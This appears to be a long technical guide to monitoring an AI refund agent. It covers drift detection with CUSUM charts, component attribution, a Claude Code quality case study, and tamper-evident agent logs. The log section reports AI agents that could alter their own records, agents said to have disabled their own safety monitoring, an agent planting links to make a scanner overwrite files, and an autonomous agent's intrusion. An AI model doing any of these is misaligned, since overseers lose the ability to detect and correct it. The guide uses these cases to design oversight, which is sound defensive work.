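The simplest chart raises an alarm on any day when the rate is more than three standard errors from 70%, that is, below 63.9% or above 76.1%. The fall of 3 points is only 1.46 standard errors, so the rate has to drop another 1.54 standard errors by chance to set off the alarm. That happens on about 6% of days, so the alarm takes about 16 days on average.

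A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, combines the evidence from several days. Page proposed it in 1954, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025). To detect a fall, the shop updates a running sum *G* each day:

*G*ₜ = max(0, *G*ₜ₋₁ + (70 − *x*ₜ) − 1.5)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's payment rate in percent, and 1.5 is the allowance, half the 3-point fall the shop wants to catch. The allowance pulls the sum back towards zero while the rate stays near 70%. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that half the shift gives the shortest average delay for a given false-alarm rate. The chart raises an alarm when *G* passes 5 standard errors, or 10.2 points. A second sum with the signs reversed detects rises.

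The first eight days after the update might look like this:

| Day | Payment rate | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 69.6% | 0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 67.8% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 66.0% | 6.9 |
| 6 | 70.4% | 5.0 |
| 7 | 64.2% | 9.3 |
| 8 | 65.0% | 12.8 (alarm) |

No single day fell below 63.9%, so the simple chart would have stayed silent.

A formula called Siegmund's approximation, which appears in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026), gives the average wait for an alarm in days:

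(*e*^(−2θ*b*) + 2θ*b* − 1) / (2θ²)

Here *b* is the limit in standard errors plus 1.166, which comes to 6.166, and θ is the average daily step in the sum, also in standard errors. After the fall, θ is 1.46 − 0.73 = 0.73, and the average wait for an alarm is about 7.5 days. If nothing has changed, θ is −0.73, and false alarms about a fall come about 7,800 days apart. Including the second sum shortens that interval to about 3,900 days.

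| Chart | Average days to detect the fall | Average days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit of three standard errors | 16 | 370 |
| CUSUM, limit of five standard errors | 8 | 3,900 |

The 370-day figure is standard, and SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* derives it from the chance of a false alarm on any one day.

### Setting the limit on real data

These figures assume that the rate varies from day to day only by chance. At a real shop, it also varies with weekends, sales and holidays. Suppose these raise the standard deviation of the daily rate from 2.05 points to 3. If the shop keeps its limit at 10.2 points, it will get a false alarm about every three months. If it raises the limit to 15 points, which is five times the new standard deviation, it will detect the fall in about 10 days and get a false alarm about every 465 days, according to tables from the statistics software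 company SAS.

*KAISEN* (2026), a study of monitoring for medical risk models, recommends deciding first how many false alarms are acceptable, then setting the limit from one's own stable data. The limit needs recalculating when the population changes. The study also points out that when people average detection delays only over the changes the chart caught, a strict limit looks better than it is, because the average leaves out the changes it missed.

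Request volume matters even more. The original refund shop gets about 34 requests a day, so its daily rate has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Its chart would need a limit of 15 standard errors to keep false alarms about nine years apart, and would take about 71 days to detect a 3-point fall. For a small shop, the chart serves as a backup check for larger changes.

### Different customers or a different agent

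Like the rise in reviews between January and March in the earlier example, a fall in the payment rate can come from different customers. Suppose that the larger shop gets claims for damaged goods and claims from customers who changed their minds:

| | Before | After, if the customers changed | After, if the agent changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims that are for damaged goods | 80% | 68% | 80% |
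| Damaged-goods claims paid | 75% | 75% | 71.25% |
| Change-of-mind claims paid | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All claims paid | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Fixed logged cases paid in a live rerun | 70% | 70% | 67% |

In the middle column, the agent treats each kind of claim as before, but more customers are making claims because they changed their minds. The chart raises the same alarm as it would if the agent had changed. Separate charts for each kind of claim would distinguish the two cases in this example, but customers can also differ in ways nobody recorded, such as how clearly they describe the damage.

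A scheduled live rerun deals with all such differences at once. Every week, the shop runs the same 500 logged cases through the current agent. Each rerun makes new calls to the model and the classifier but takes the date and the order lookups from the log. The customers in these cases never change, so a lasting fall in their payment rate must come from the agent. If 5% of the cases change outcome, the shop can usually detect a shift of about 3 points with a set of 500.

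If the live rate falls but the rerun stays at 70%, the most likely explanation is a change in customers. The main exception is a new kind of request. If the shop started selling furniture last month, a fixed set of cases from January can't show how the agent treats furniture claims, so the shop should also rerun some recent cases.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A weekly test that raises an alarm whenever *p* is below 0.05 will do so by chance two or three times a year. Before acting on an alarm, the shop should repeat the test on a different set of logged cases.

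### A combined schedule

The larger shop could combine the checks like this:

| Check | How often | Cost | What an alarm means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Hourly for the model, nightly for the classifier | About $0.14 to $2.20 a year for the model, plus 50 classifier scores a night | Something behind the name has changed |
| CUSUM on the payment rate | Daily | No model calls, but staff time for each alarm | Decisions have shifted, because of the agent or the customers |
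| Live rerun of 500 logged cases | Weekly, and after any other alarm | About $19 each time, or $980 a year | The agent treats the same cases differently |

The rerun cost assumes three model calls per case, each with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, at the log-probability study's prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Since 500 cases are one day's requests, a weekly rerun adds about 14% to the shop's model bill.

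The shop uses the cheap checks to decide when to rerun its 500 cases, which costs more. Suppose the provider updates the model early on a Tuesday. The probes raise an alarm by Wednesday, and the shop reruns the cases the same day. If their payment rate has fallen to 67%, the shop can start swapping components to find the cause about a week before the CUSUM would have raised an alarm. At 500 requests a day, a week's delay would mean about 105 fewer payments than under the old model. If the rerun shows no difference, the shop records the date of the change and starts a new reference for the probes.

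The shop should read its provider's terms before it starts. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or have broader clauses against competing products that might cover it. These clauses are probably not aimed at a customer testing its own refund agent, but Cohere's terms prohibit benchmarking outright, so it would be wise to get written permission.

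## Finding which component caused the change

A live rerun can show that an agent now treats old cases differently, but not why. The provider may have updated the model, the vendor may have retrained the classifier, and the shop may have released a new rule bundle. To find the cause, the shop reruns the same cases with every combination of old and new components.

### A worked example

Suppose the larger shop's old version pays 71% of 2,000 logged cases and its current version pays 65%. All three parts have changed in between, which gives eight combinations:

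| Model | Classifier | Rule bundle | Paid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | Old | 71% | |
| New | Old | Old | 70% | −1 |
| Old | New | Old | 67% | −4 |
| Old | Old | New | 71% | 0 |
| New | New | Old | 65% | −6 |
| New | Old | New | 70% | −1 |
| Old | New | New | 67% | −4 |
| New | New | New | 65% | −6 |

The new rules never change the payment rate, although flips in opposite directions could be cancelling out. The new model alone lowers the rate by 1 point and the new classifier alone lowers it by 4. That makes 5 points, but together they lower it by 6. The extra point is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both parts are new:

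65 − 70 − 67 + 71 = −1

The change arises because this shop's classifier also reads a short summary of the claim, which the model writes. The old model wrote "lamp arrived broken". The new one writes "customer alleges lamp arrived broken, no photo", and the retrained classifier gives that wording a higher score. The old classifier ignored such wording.

The shop can check this explanation by running the new model with the new classifier, but giving the classifier the old model's summaries. If the payment rate rises to 66%, the summaries account for the extra point. If it stays at 65%, the model and classifier interact in some other way, perhaps through the amounts the new model proposes.

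If the shop swaps the parts one after another, the results depend on the order. Swapping the model first lowers the rate from 71% to 70%, and then swapping the classifier lowers it to 65%, so the classifier seems to account for 5 points. If the classifier goes first, it accounts for 4 points and the model for 2. The Shapley value, which averages over the possible orders, is 4.5 points for the classifier and 1.5 for the model. This is convenient for a summary but hides the interaction, so the shop should separately report 4 points for the classifier alone, 1 for the model alone and 1 for their interaction.

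To decide what to restore, the shop should start from the current version. Restoring the old classifier raises the rate from 65% to 70%, while restoring the old model raises it only to 67%. The shop should still read the flipped cases before restoring either.

### Cost and chance

The shop can test all eight combinations with four sets of model runs, one for each pairing of model and bundle. Each pairing needs its own runs because the bundle contains the system prompt. The fraud score isn't part of the model's input, so the shop can save the model's output and pass it through both classifiers. Both then get exactly the same text, which removes one source of chance. The four sets, of 2,000 cases each, would cost about $300 at the prices used earlier.

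An interaction of 1 point is 20 cases out of 2,000. Suppose the new classifier stops 80 payments when it reads the old model's output and 100 when it reads the new model's, and 60 of those payments are the same. It then stops 20 payments only with the old model's output and 40 only with the new model's. McNemar's test gives 20²/60 ≈ 6.7 and a *p*-value of about 0.01, so the interaction is probably real. With a quarter as many cases, the counts would be 5 and 10 and the *p*-value about 0.3.

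Each extra part doubles the number of combinations, so ten parts would need 1,024. The shop can start with fewer by adding the new parts to the old version one at a time, then restoring the old parts in the current version one at a time. With the two complete versions, that makes 22 combinations. The shop can then test all combinations of only the parts that made a difference.

### When an old version is gone

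If the provider has withdrawn the old model, the shop can still fill in much of the table from the log. The log holds what the old model wrote about each case, and the shop can pass that text through either classifier. If the new bundle changes only thresholds or other checks that come after the model, the shop can also try both bundles on that text.

The log only records how the old model responded to inputs it received, so if the new bundle changes the system prompt, nobody can find out how the old model would have responded to the new one. The shop can still measure the new prompt's effect on the new model, but its effect on the old model may have been different. The log also gives no noise floor for the old model unless the shop stored the repeat runs recommended earlier.

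If the old classifier has been withdrawn, the shop can't fill in the 70% row, because the log contains that classifier's scores for the old model's summaries but not for the new model's. The shop can still attribute 4 points to the new classifier on the old summaries, but it can't split the other 2 between the model and the interaction.

Whatever the other components don't explain includes the effects of any changes to the harness, the tools and anything else that nobody versioned, so it can't safely be attributed entirely to a withdrawn model.

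### Removing prompt lines one at a time

If the bundle turns out to be responsible, the shop can compare the old and new bundles and remove each new line in turn. Researchers call this an ablation. Suppose a different release adds five lines to the system prompt, and the payment rate falls from 71% to 68% with everything else unchanged:

| System prompt | Paid |
|---|---|
| Old | 71.0% |
| New, with all five added lines | 68.0% |
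| New, without "keep answers under 50 words" | 70.5% |
| New, without "give a reason for every refund" | 69.5% |
| New, without any one of the other three lines | about 68.2% |
| Old, plus "keep answers under 50 words" | 70.0% |

The length limit does the most harm. An agent that must justify every refund in 50 words may avoid paying complicated claims. The limit causes a drop of 1 point by itself and 2.5 points alongside the other lines, so a test that only added it to the old prompt would have missed most of the harm.

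Removing one line at a time can also miss a cause. If two lines have the same effect, removing only one changes nothing, so the shop should try removing them together. As with the weekly reruns, some results will look significant by chance, so the shop should retest any suspect line on new cases.

When a release changes many lines, halving is quicker. The shop removes half of the new lines, sees whether the effect remains, and repeats this on the half that contains the cause. This finds one faulty line among 64 in six rounds, but it can fail if the cause is a pair of lines that end up in different halves.

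### Three overlapping causes in Claude Code

Attribution is harder when several changes overlap, as they did in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Two of the three changes described at the start affected settings or prompt text, which belong to the rule bundle, and one was a harness bug. Anthropic gives dates for each, which make this timeline for users who kept their software up to date:

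| Dates in 2026 | Lower reasoning default | Bug that discarded reasoning | Prompt line on length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Active | | |
| 26 March–6 April | Active | Active | |
| 7–9 April | | Active | |
| 10–15 April | | | |
| 16–19 April | | | Active |

**The reasoning default.** When Anthropic released its Opus 4.6 model in Claude Code in February, it set the default reasoning effort to high. Some users found that the model thought so long that the screen seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster, so the company made it the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the product. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people stayed on medium. The company, which now calls the change "the wrong tradeoff", restored the high default on 7 April.

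Anthropic's servers keep a temporary copy of a recent conversation so that the next request takes less computing. That copy is gone after an hour without activity, so on 26 March Anthropic tried to save work by dropping old reasoning when a user returned. Because of a bug, the harness then set every later request to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step disappeared. These requests also couldn't use the temporary copy, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast.

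The faulty code passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions idle for over an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal version queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. Anthropic took over a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April.

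Replaying old sessions might have caught this bug before release, but only if the replay used the logged times. A replay that sent each message immediately after the previous one would never have reached the one-hour limit.

Anthropic later ran a substitution test on its automated reviewer, giving it the faulty code again with two different models. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

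Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, so Anthropic added a prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and limit final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It released the instruction and the new model on the same day, 16 April, so a user who noticed worse code that day could easily have blamed the model.

Anthropic separated the two by removing lines from the system prompt during its broader tests. The 3% drop mentioned earlier appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so the line did harm even with the older model. The company removed the line on 20 April. Anthropic gives no margin of error for the 3%, and it attributes the harm to the line "in combination with other prompt changes", so the line alone might have done less.

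InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who still found the length instructions in the prompt after Anthropic announced it had removed them. A prompt hash in each session's log would have made that easy to check.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the prompt, and continues to remove lines to measure their effects. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu was asked whether the team could be sure that a prompt edit had improved the product. Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence", and added that the team turns users' complaints into new tests. Each model now has its own system prompt, and those for the newest models are 80% shorter. A line's effect on one model may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another.

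### An analysis from users' own logs

While Anthropic was still investigating, some users tried to find the cause themselves. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a complaint with a long analysis on Claude Code's GitHub page, according to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed logs from Laurenzo's collaborator Ben Vanik and wrote the text. Vanik published a copy of the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

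It covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April, with 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026) points out that this was possible only because Claude Code saves each session on the user's own computer. The main measures were:

| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
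| Edits to files that Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections, such as "oh wait", per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Claude Code had also begun to leave reasoning text out of the session files. The share of reasoning blocks with no text rose from 1.5% on 5 March to 58% on 8 March and 100% from 12 March. The analysis estimated the length of the missing text from the length of the encrypted signature that accompanies each block. In the 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature, the two lengths had a correlation of 0.971. By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters before 9 February to 720 in late February and about 600 after 12 March.

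Vanik's copy proposes that Claude was reasoning less and therefore editing code before reading enough of it. It links the decline in quality to the hiding of reasoning, partly because another complaint about quality had appeared on 8 March, the day the hidden share passed 50%. It also suggests that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy, because the estimated length of the reasoning varied more by time of day after its text disappeared.

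### Anthropic's reply

Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, answered on GitHub and on Hacker News, where he posts as bcherny. He said that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" that did not affect how much the model reasoned. Someone analyzing local files would find no reasoning text and could wrongly conclude that the model had not reasoned.

Cherny offered two other explanations for the shorter reasoning. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason at each turn, when Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February. It had then lowered the default effort level on 3 March, though Anthropic's later account dates that change to 4 March.

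Hours later, Cherny examined five sessions from a different user who was still getting bad results. Anthropic's records showed that every request had used high effort, so the lower default wasn't the cause. In the turns where Claude had invented facts, such as a version number for a payment service, it had not reasoned at all. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off. One commenter said this made a huge difference, but the user with the five sessions soon reported more failures. According to vibecodehq, Laurenzo had already tried different effort settings, and none helped.

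### Comparing the logs with the dates

The analysis is good evidence that Claude Code's behaviour in Vanik's projects changed a great deal, because the counts of reads and edits don't depend on hidden text or on anyone's impression of quality. *The Claude Code Nerf* reports that a public benchmark that tested Claude Code every day showed nothing unusual at the time, so the logs revealed a change that the benchmark's pass rate had not.

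The evidence about the cause is much weaker. Most of the fall in reads per edit, from 6.6 to 2.8, came before 8 March, when most reasoning was still visible. The estimated length of the reasoning also hardly changed once the text was hidden. Both facts fit Cherny's statement that hiding the reasoning affected only the display, but they don't prove it, because Anthropic's account describes a display change that altered how another bug behaved.

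The comparison also mixes several changes together. Cherny's date for the switch to Opus 4.6 and adaptive thinking is the day after the 2,200-character baseline ends, so the baseline probably reflects an older model. Vanik also ran one to three sessions at a time in February but five to ten or more in March, spread over ten projects. The early period has only about 1,160 edits (inferred from its 72 edits to unread files, which were 6.2% of the total), compared with roughly 15,000 in the last period.

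Vanik wrote a script that stopped Claude from giving up early or avoiding responsibility. It was triggered 173 times after 8 March and never before, but this difference deserves little weight. Vanik wrote the script in response to this behaviour and added each phrase it searched for after an incident, so the zero before 8 March may only reflect when the script came into use. Searching the older sessions for the same phrases would make a fairer comparison.

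InfoQ writes that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified. This can be only partly right, because the logs end on 1 April and so cover four weeks of the lower default, one week of the reasoning bug and none of the prompt line. None of the three can explain the fall in February. The new model, adaptive thinking and the change in Vanik's work are all possible causes of that fall, and we can't separate their effects using the logs.

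To find which component caused the change, someone would have to run the same tasks with one part changed at a time. Outsiders couldn't restore Anthropic's earlier server settings or see which experiments applied to their requests, but they could have tested some of the explanations. Cherny named settings that bring back reasoning summaries and turn off adaptive thinking. A user could take 50 old tasks, restore the code as it stood before each one, and run them several times with each setting on and off, in random order. If showing the summaries made no difference to reads per edit, that would support Anthropic's reply more directly than the dates do. If turning off adaptive thinking raised the number of reads, that would suggest a cause missing from Anthropic's list of three.

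## Protecting the log against alteration, gaps and leaks

A replay can't be more reliable than its log. In February, the refund agent paid $350 without a person's approval because a support manager had raised the limit from $200 to $500. If the manager could also edit the log, a few changes would make the payment look approved, and later replays would match the altered version.

### Who might alter a log

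Besides employees like the manager, the shop itself might want to alter the log to hide a wrongful refusal from a customer who is suing. An intruder who has tricked the agent into paying refunds would want to remove the evidence. The agent may also be able to change its own records if the log sits in a folder that its tools can reach. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

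An agent recorded by NovaFabric, the open-source recorder described earlier, can write to the folder that holds its own record. Before a release in 2026, an agent could plant a link there that made NovaFabric's scanner rewrite a file elsewhere on the computer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains that the release began treating the folder as untrusted once the agent has stopped. The software removes any links or special files it finds there and marks the record as tampered with.

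### Protecting three entries

Here are three entries for the $350 refund, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model proposes a refund of $350 | 0000 | 4f1a |
| 2 | Rule check: amount $350, limit $500, pay without a person | 4f1a | 9c27 |
| 3 | Payment of $350 | 9c27 | b803 |

The simplest protection is append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents old ones from being changed or deleted. Some cloud services can enforce this for a fixed period, even against the account's owner. If the shop only sets a rule in its own database, an administrator can switch the rule off, edit entry 2 and switch the rule back on without leaving any trace in the entries.

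A hash chain makes simple edits visible. Each hash covers the entry's number *i*, its contents *e*ᵢ and the hash before it:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, *e*ᵢ)

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions from a separate machine, builds its log this way. If the manager changes "limit $500" to "limit $200", entry 2 no longer produces the hash 9c27. Replacing 9c27 with the new hash leaves a mismatch in entry 3, which still lists 9c27 as the previous hash. But the manager can make the chain valid again by updating that value and recomputing entry 3's own hash. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

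A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the hashes of the three entries' contents, the root is

*R* = H(H(*a*, *b*), *c*)

An auditor who has *R* can confirm that entry 3 is in the log using only H(*a*, *b*), without seeing the other entries. This is useful when a log holds many customers' messages. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design whose proofs take only 3 kilobytes for a log of 80 million events. But the shop can still rebuild the whole tree after an edit, just as it can recompute a chain.

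Older NovaFabric logs repeated the last hash in the tree when the number of entries was odd, so the lists *a*, *b*, *c* and *a*, *b*, *c*, *c* had the same root. Here *c* is the payment, so a log with one $350 refund would have had the same root as a log with two. Newer logs use a root that depends on the number of entries.

A digital signature proves that someone with a particular private key signed these exact entries. It doesn't prove who signed them or whether they are true. If the harness holds the key, an intruder who takes over the harness can sign anything. The key is safer in a separate service, though the operator can still use it to sign a rewritten log.

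An outside timestamping service adds the time and its own signature to the root. This proves that the root existed by then, so a log rewritten in March can't carry a timestamp from February. The verifier has to choose which services to trust, because anyone can create a timestamping certificate and sign any time they like. NovaFabric labels a timestamp "unanchored" if the verifier hasn't named a trusted service. A timestamp doesn't rule out a second log, because the shop could have two versions stamped in February and later show whichever one suits it.

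To prevent this, other people need copies of the root. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source recorder by Brian Kuan that needs an outside witness to regularly store the number of entries and the latest hash. A witness run by the shop itself wouldn't convince anyone else. Kuan plans to sell a witness service, but the argument for an outside witness doesn't depend on that. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also notes that an append-only log run by the operator still requires trust in the operator. Timing matters too, because if the shop sends out copies at midnight, someone can rewrite the day's entries until then.

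The table shows which changes each protection would reveal. The last column assumes that the copy left the shop before the change.

| What happens | Hash chain | Chain signed with a key kept elsewhere | Outside copy of the latest hash and entry count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 and nothing else | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Someone edits entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | Missed | Caught | Caught |
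| Someone deletes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The shop edits entry 2, recomputes the hashes and signs again | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| The harness writes a false entry 2 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The harness never writes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last two rows matter most. If a bug makes the harness log a fraud score of 0.78 when the classifier returned 0.87, the chain will preserve the wrong score.

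In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues grade the protection of a log on four levels:

- Level 0 has no protection, so people can change entries unnoticed.
- Level 1 is append-only. Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes tie them together.
- Level 2 is hash-chained, so changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- Level 3 is signed, so an outsider can check the log without relying on the system that produced it.

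The scale doesn't cover outside copies. A log that the shop rewrote and signed again this morning would still be at Level 3, so an auditor should also ask who else holds the root and how long they have held it. Signing an old log doesn't make its earlier entries reliable, because the signature only protects against changes made after signing.

### The cost of checking a log

NovaFabric checks its signing log by recomputing the root from every stored hash. For a million entries, this takes 1.36 seconds, or about 1.9 seconds including the database. The project had set a target of under 200 milliseconds for 99% of checks at this size. No release met the target, despite a claim to the contrary in one release note, and the project has withdrawn it. A faster method exists, but it would give a weaker guarantee. Seyedkazemi Ardebili recommends treating the full check as a scheduled audit that takes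 roughly 1.2 to 2 seconds per million entries.

That is fast enough for either refund shop. With twelve entries per request, the original shop produces 144,000 entries a year, which would take about 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to check. A company with a million requests a day would need about 1.5 to 2.5 hours to check a year's log if the time grew in proportion to the number of entries. This check covers only the stored hashes. To find out whether the records still match them, the software also has to read and hash the records.

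### Entries that never reached the log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a fictional example of a valid log with a gap. A firm's agent sends documents by email, and its signed, hash-chained log passes every check. The log lists three emails, but the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth through a route that isn't logged, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

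Zhao also proves that no check of the agent's own log can rule out such a gap. An agent that sends three permitted emails leaves the same log as one that also sends a forbidden email but doesn't log it. Any method that reads only the log must therefore give the same result for both. If that result is "every email followed the policy", it is wrong for the second agent.

Designers differ in how clearly they state this limit. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Mandato* (2026), a design that restricts agents to signed permissions, says an auditor can verify "completeness and integrity without trusting the operator". By Zhao's argument, an auditor can do this only for entries that reached the log.

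In an experiment in *Hearsay* (2026), researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that a harness keeps about itself. According to Zhao, a hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while comparing the log with one kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The outside log, or ledger, records every request to the model and every reply, like the proxy log recommended earlier. Each log is checked against the other, so the comparison finds inventions and rewrites as well as omissions.

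The chain predictably scored zero, because it accepts whatever the harness writes. The ledger's perfect score is more informative, but even if the 28 faults were typical, a ledger that misses up to about 10% of such faults could plausibly have caught them all. The comparison also had to be automatic, because people or programs that only read the ledger did no better than without it. They mostly cited the agent's own words, and the ledger only shows that the agent wrote them, not that they were true.

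### When logging fails

If the log stops accepting entries, the harness can let the agent continue or make it stop. NovaFabric lets it continue by default. It counts the lost events in a file that becomes part of the record, so a reader knows that something is missing. The project's future work includes a mode that aborts a run when NovaFabric can't seal the record. The software that forwards records from a computing cluster already doesn't send a batch it can't sign.

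For the larger shop, a half-hour failure would affect about 10 requests, of which about 7 would normally end in a payment:

| | Agent continues | Agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on customers | No delay | About 10 people wait |
| Effect on the log | About 7 payments have no record | No payment lacks a record |
| What an attacker gains by filling the log's disk | Unrecorded payments | A way to stop all refunds |

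The shop can decide for each kind of action whether it may go ahead without a log entry. An order lookup can, although nobody will be able to replay that case, but a payment should wait until its entry is saved. To get through short failures, the harness can store entries on its own disk and send them later, stopping payments only if that disk fails too.

Gaps can also bias tests for rule drift, because logging is more likely to fail when the system is busy. If most of the lost records come from the holiday rush, a case set drawn from the log will contain too few holiday claims.

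### Checking for gaps

If log entries are numbered in sequence, a jump from entry 41 to entry 43 shows that entry 42 was removed. The checker in aiAuthZ reports such a jump separately from a broken link or an altered entry. But if the harness assigns a number only when it writes an entry, an action it never logs leaves no jump. The shop could have a separate service issue a number before each payment, so that an unlogged payment leaves a gap in the sequence.

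A better check is to match the log against records that the agent can't write. For February, the shop might compare its log with the payment company's statement:

| | Refunds |
|---|---|
| In both, with the same identifier and amount | 748 |
| Only on the statement | 2 |
| Only in the log | 1 |

The statement has 750 refunds and the log has 749, so comparing only the totals would have suggested one problem instead of three. The two refunds that appear only on the statement could be unlogged payments by the agent or payments by an employee using the same account. Giving the agent its own payment account would distinguish between these explanations. The refund that appears only in the log may be a false entry, or the payment company may have processed it on 1 March.

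Refusals don't appear on a bank statement, so if the agent started refusing more customers and failed to log some of those refusals, the logged payments would still match the statement. The shop should therefore also check the log against its incoming messages for requests with no recorded outcome.

If the system that stores approvals lost an hour of data, a $350 refund from that hour may have no approval on file even though someone approved it. Zhao would call that refund undecidable and report the lost data as a separate fault. If the approval records for the period are complete, a single unapproved refund above $200 disproves the claim that a person approved every refund above that amount. Supporting the claim is harder, because someone has to match every payment to an approval.

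### Recovering authorship without a log

Logs sometimes go missing. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face and took about 17,600 actions over five days. Kuan told Zorz that, according to Hugging Face's write-up, the company could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

*When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to identify which of several agents wrote each part of a text when no log survives. Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the odds of it picking each word. An auditor with all the keys slides a window along the text, scores how well each key fits the words in it, and looks for places where the best-fitting key changes.

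With teams of four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models that saw only the text managed 19% to 32%, and two existing methods of marking text managed 74% to 84%. In a second test, the task was to name the agent responsible for a failure:

| Transcript | Correct without the hidden signal | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 35–54% | 33–54% |
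| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Boundaries between messages corrupted | 25–34% | 35–37% |

The ranges cover three ways of searching the transcript. When the names were missing, the signal raised the success rate from near zero to less than one in four.

The method works only if someone sets up the keys in advance and can change how the model picks its words, which a customer of a hosted model normally can't do. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers didn't test the method against someone trying to remove or forge the signal. The method can recover authorship but not a missing fraud score, threshold or approval, so it can't make a refund replayable.

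### Personal data and later replay

A full replay needs the customer's exact words, order and claim history, and the shop may have to delete these. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges this conflict but does not resolve it. A log can also hold more than its owner expects. For example, NovaFabric currently stores the text of prompts and replies at every capture level, including the one called "minimal".

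Redaction replaces personal details before the harness writes an entry, so "Maria Lopez, 14 Elm Street" becomes "[NAME], [ADDRESS]". If it also replaces the delivery date, a live rerun can't apply the 30-day limit. Redaction can also miss sensitive data. NovaFabric's scanner for secrets searches for known patterns and misses passwords, several kinds of access key and personal data in general, so personal data needs separate masking software. To measure how redaction affects replay, the shop can run the same version of the agent on recent cases before and after redaction and compare the flip rate with the noise floor.

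Alternatively, the shop can keep only hashes in the log and store the content elsewhere. It can then delete a customer's message without breaking the chain. Halo-record never stores the raw inputs to an agent's actions, so its records, like those in Sharif's draft standard, can't support a full replay.

A hash can still reveal content that is easy to guess. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion ten-digit phone numbers in under a minute and find the one that matches. The shop should therefore add a long random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the content, and delete both together.

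The shop encrypts each customer's content with a separate key. Destroying that key makes every copy of the content unreadable, including those in backups, as long as no backup of the key survives. aiAuthZ clears old encrypted content but keeps each entry's hash and decision, so the chain remains valid. It logs the deletion as a new entry.

NovaFabric can encrypt the personal data it detects under a separate key for each customer, but this doesn't cover images or very large files. It won't destroy a key during a legal hold, which is an order to preserve evidence. Holds currently apply to a whole registry, so one lawsuit can delay deletion of every customer's data. An older NovaFabric command reported successful deletions without deleting anything, so the shop should test deletion by trying to read the data afterwards.

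All three methods can leave the chain valid, but they affect replay differently:

| Method | Re-evaluating the rules | Re-scoring and live reruns | Recorded replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction before logging | Works if the amount, score and dates remain | Run on altered text | Works if the software redacts new requests the same way before matching them |
| Deleting content and keeping its hash | Works if the amount, score and dates remain | Impossible | Stops when it needs the deleted text |
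| Destroying the customer's key | Works if the amount, score and dates remain unencrypted | Impossible | Stops when it needs the encrypted text |

Deletion also weakens the fixed baseline. If 1% of customers ask for deletion each month, a set of 2,000 cases shrinks to about 1,770 in a year. Customers who had a dispute may be more likely to ask, so the remaining cases could also become less representative. The shop can write fictional replacements that keep the kind of claim and the approximate amount but change the names and wording. It should run each replacement on the baseline version while that version is still available, to check that the outcome matches the original's.

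### How much space the log needs

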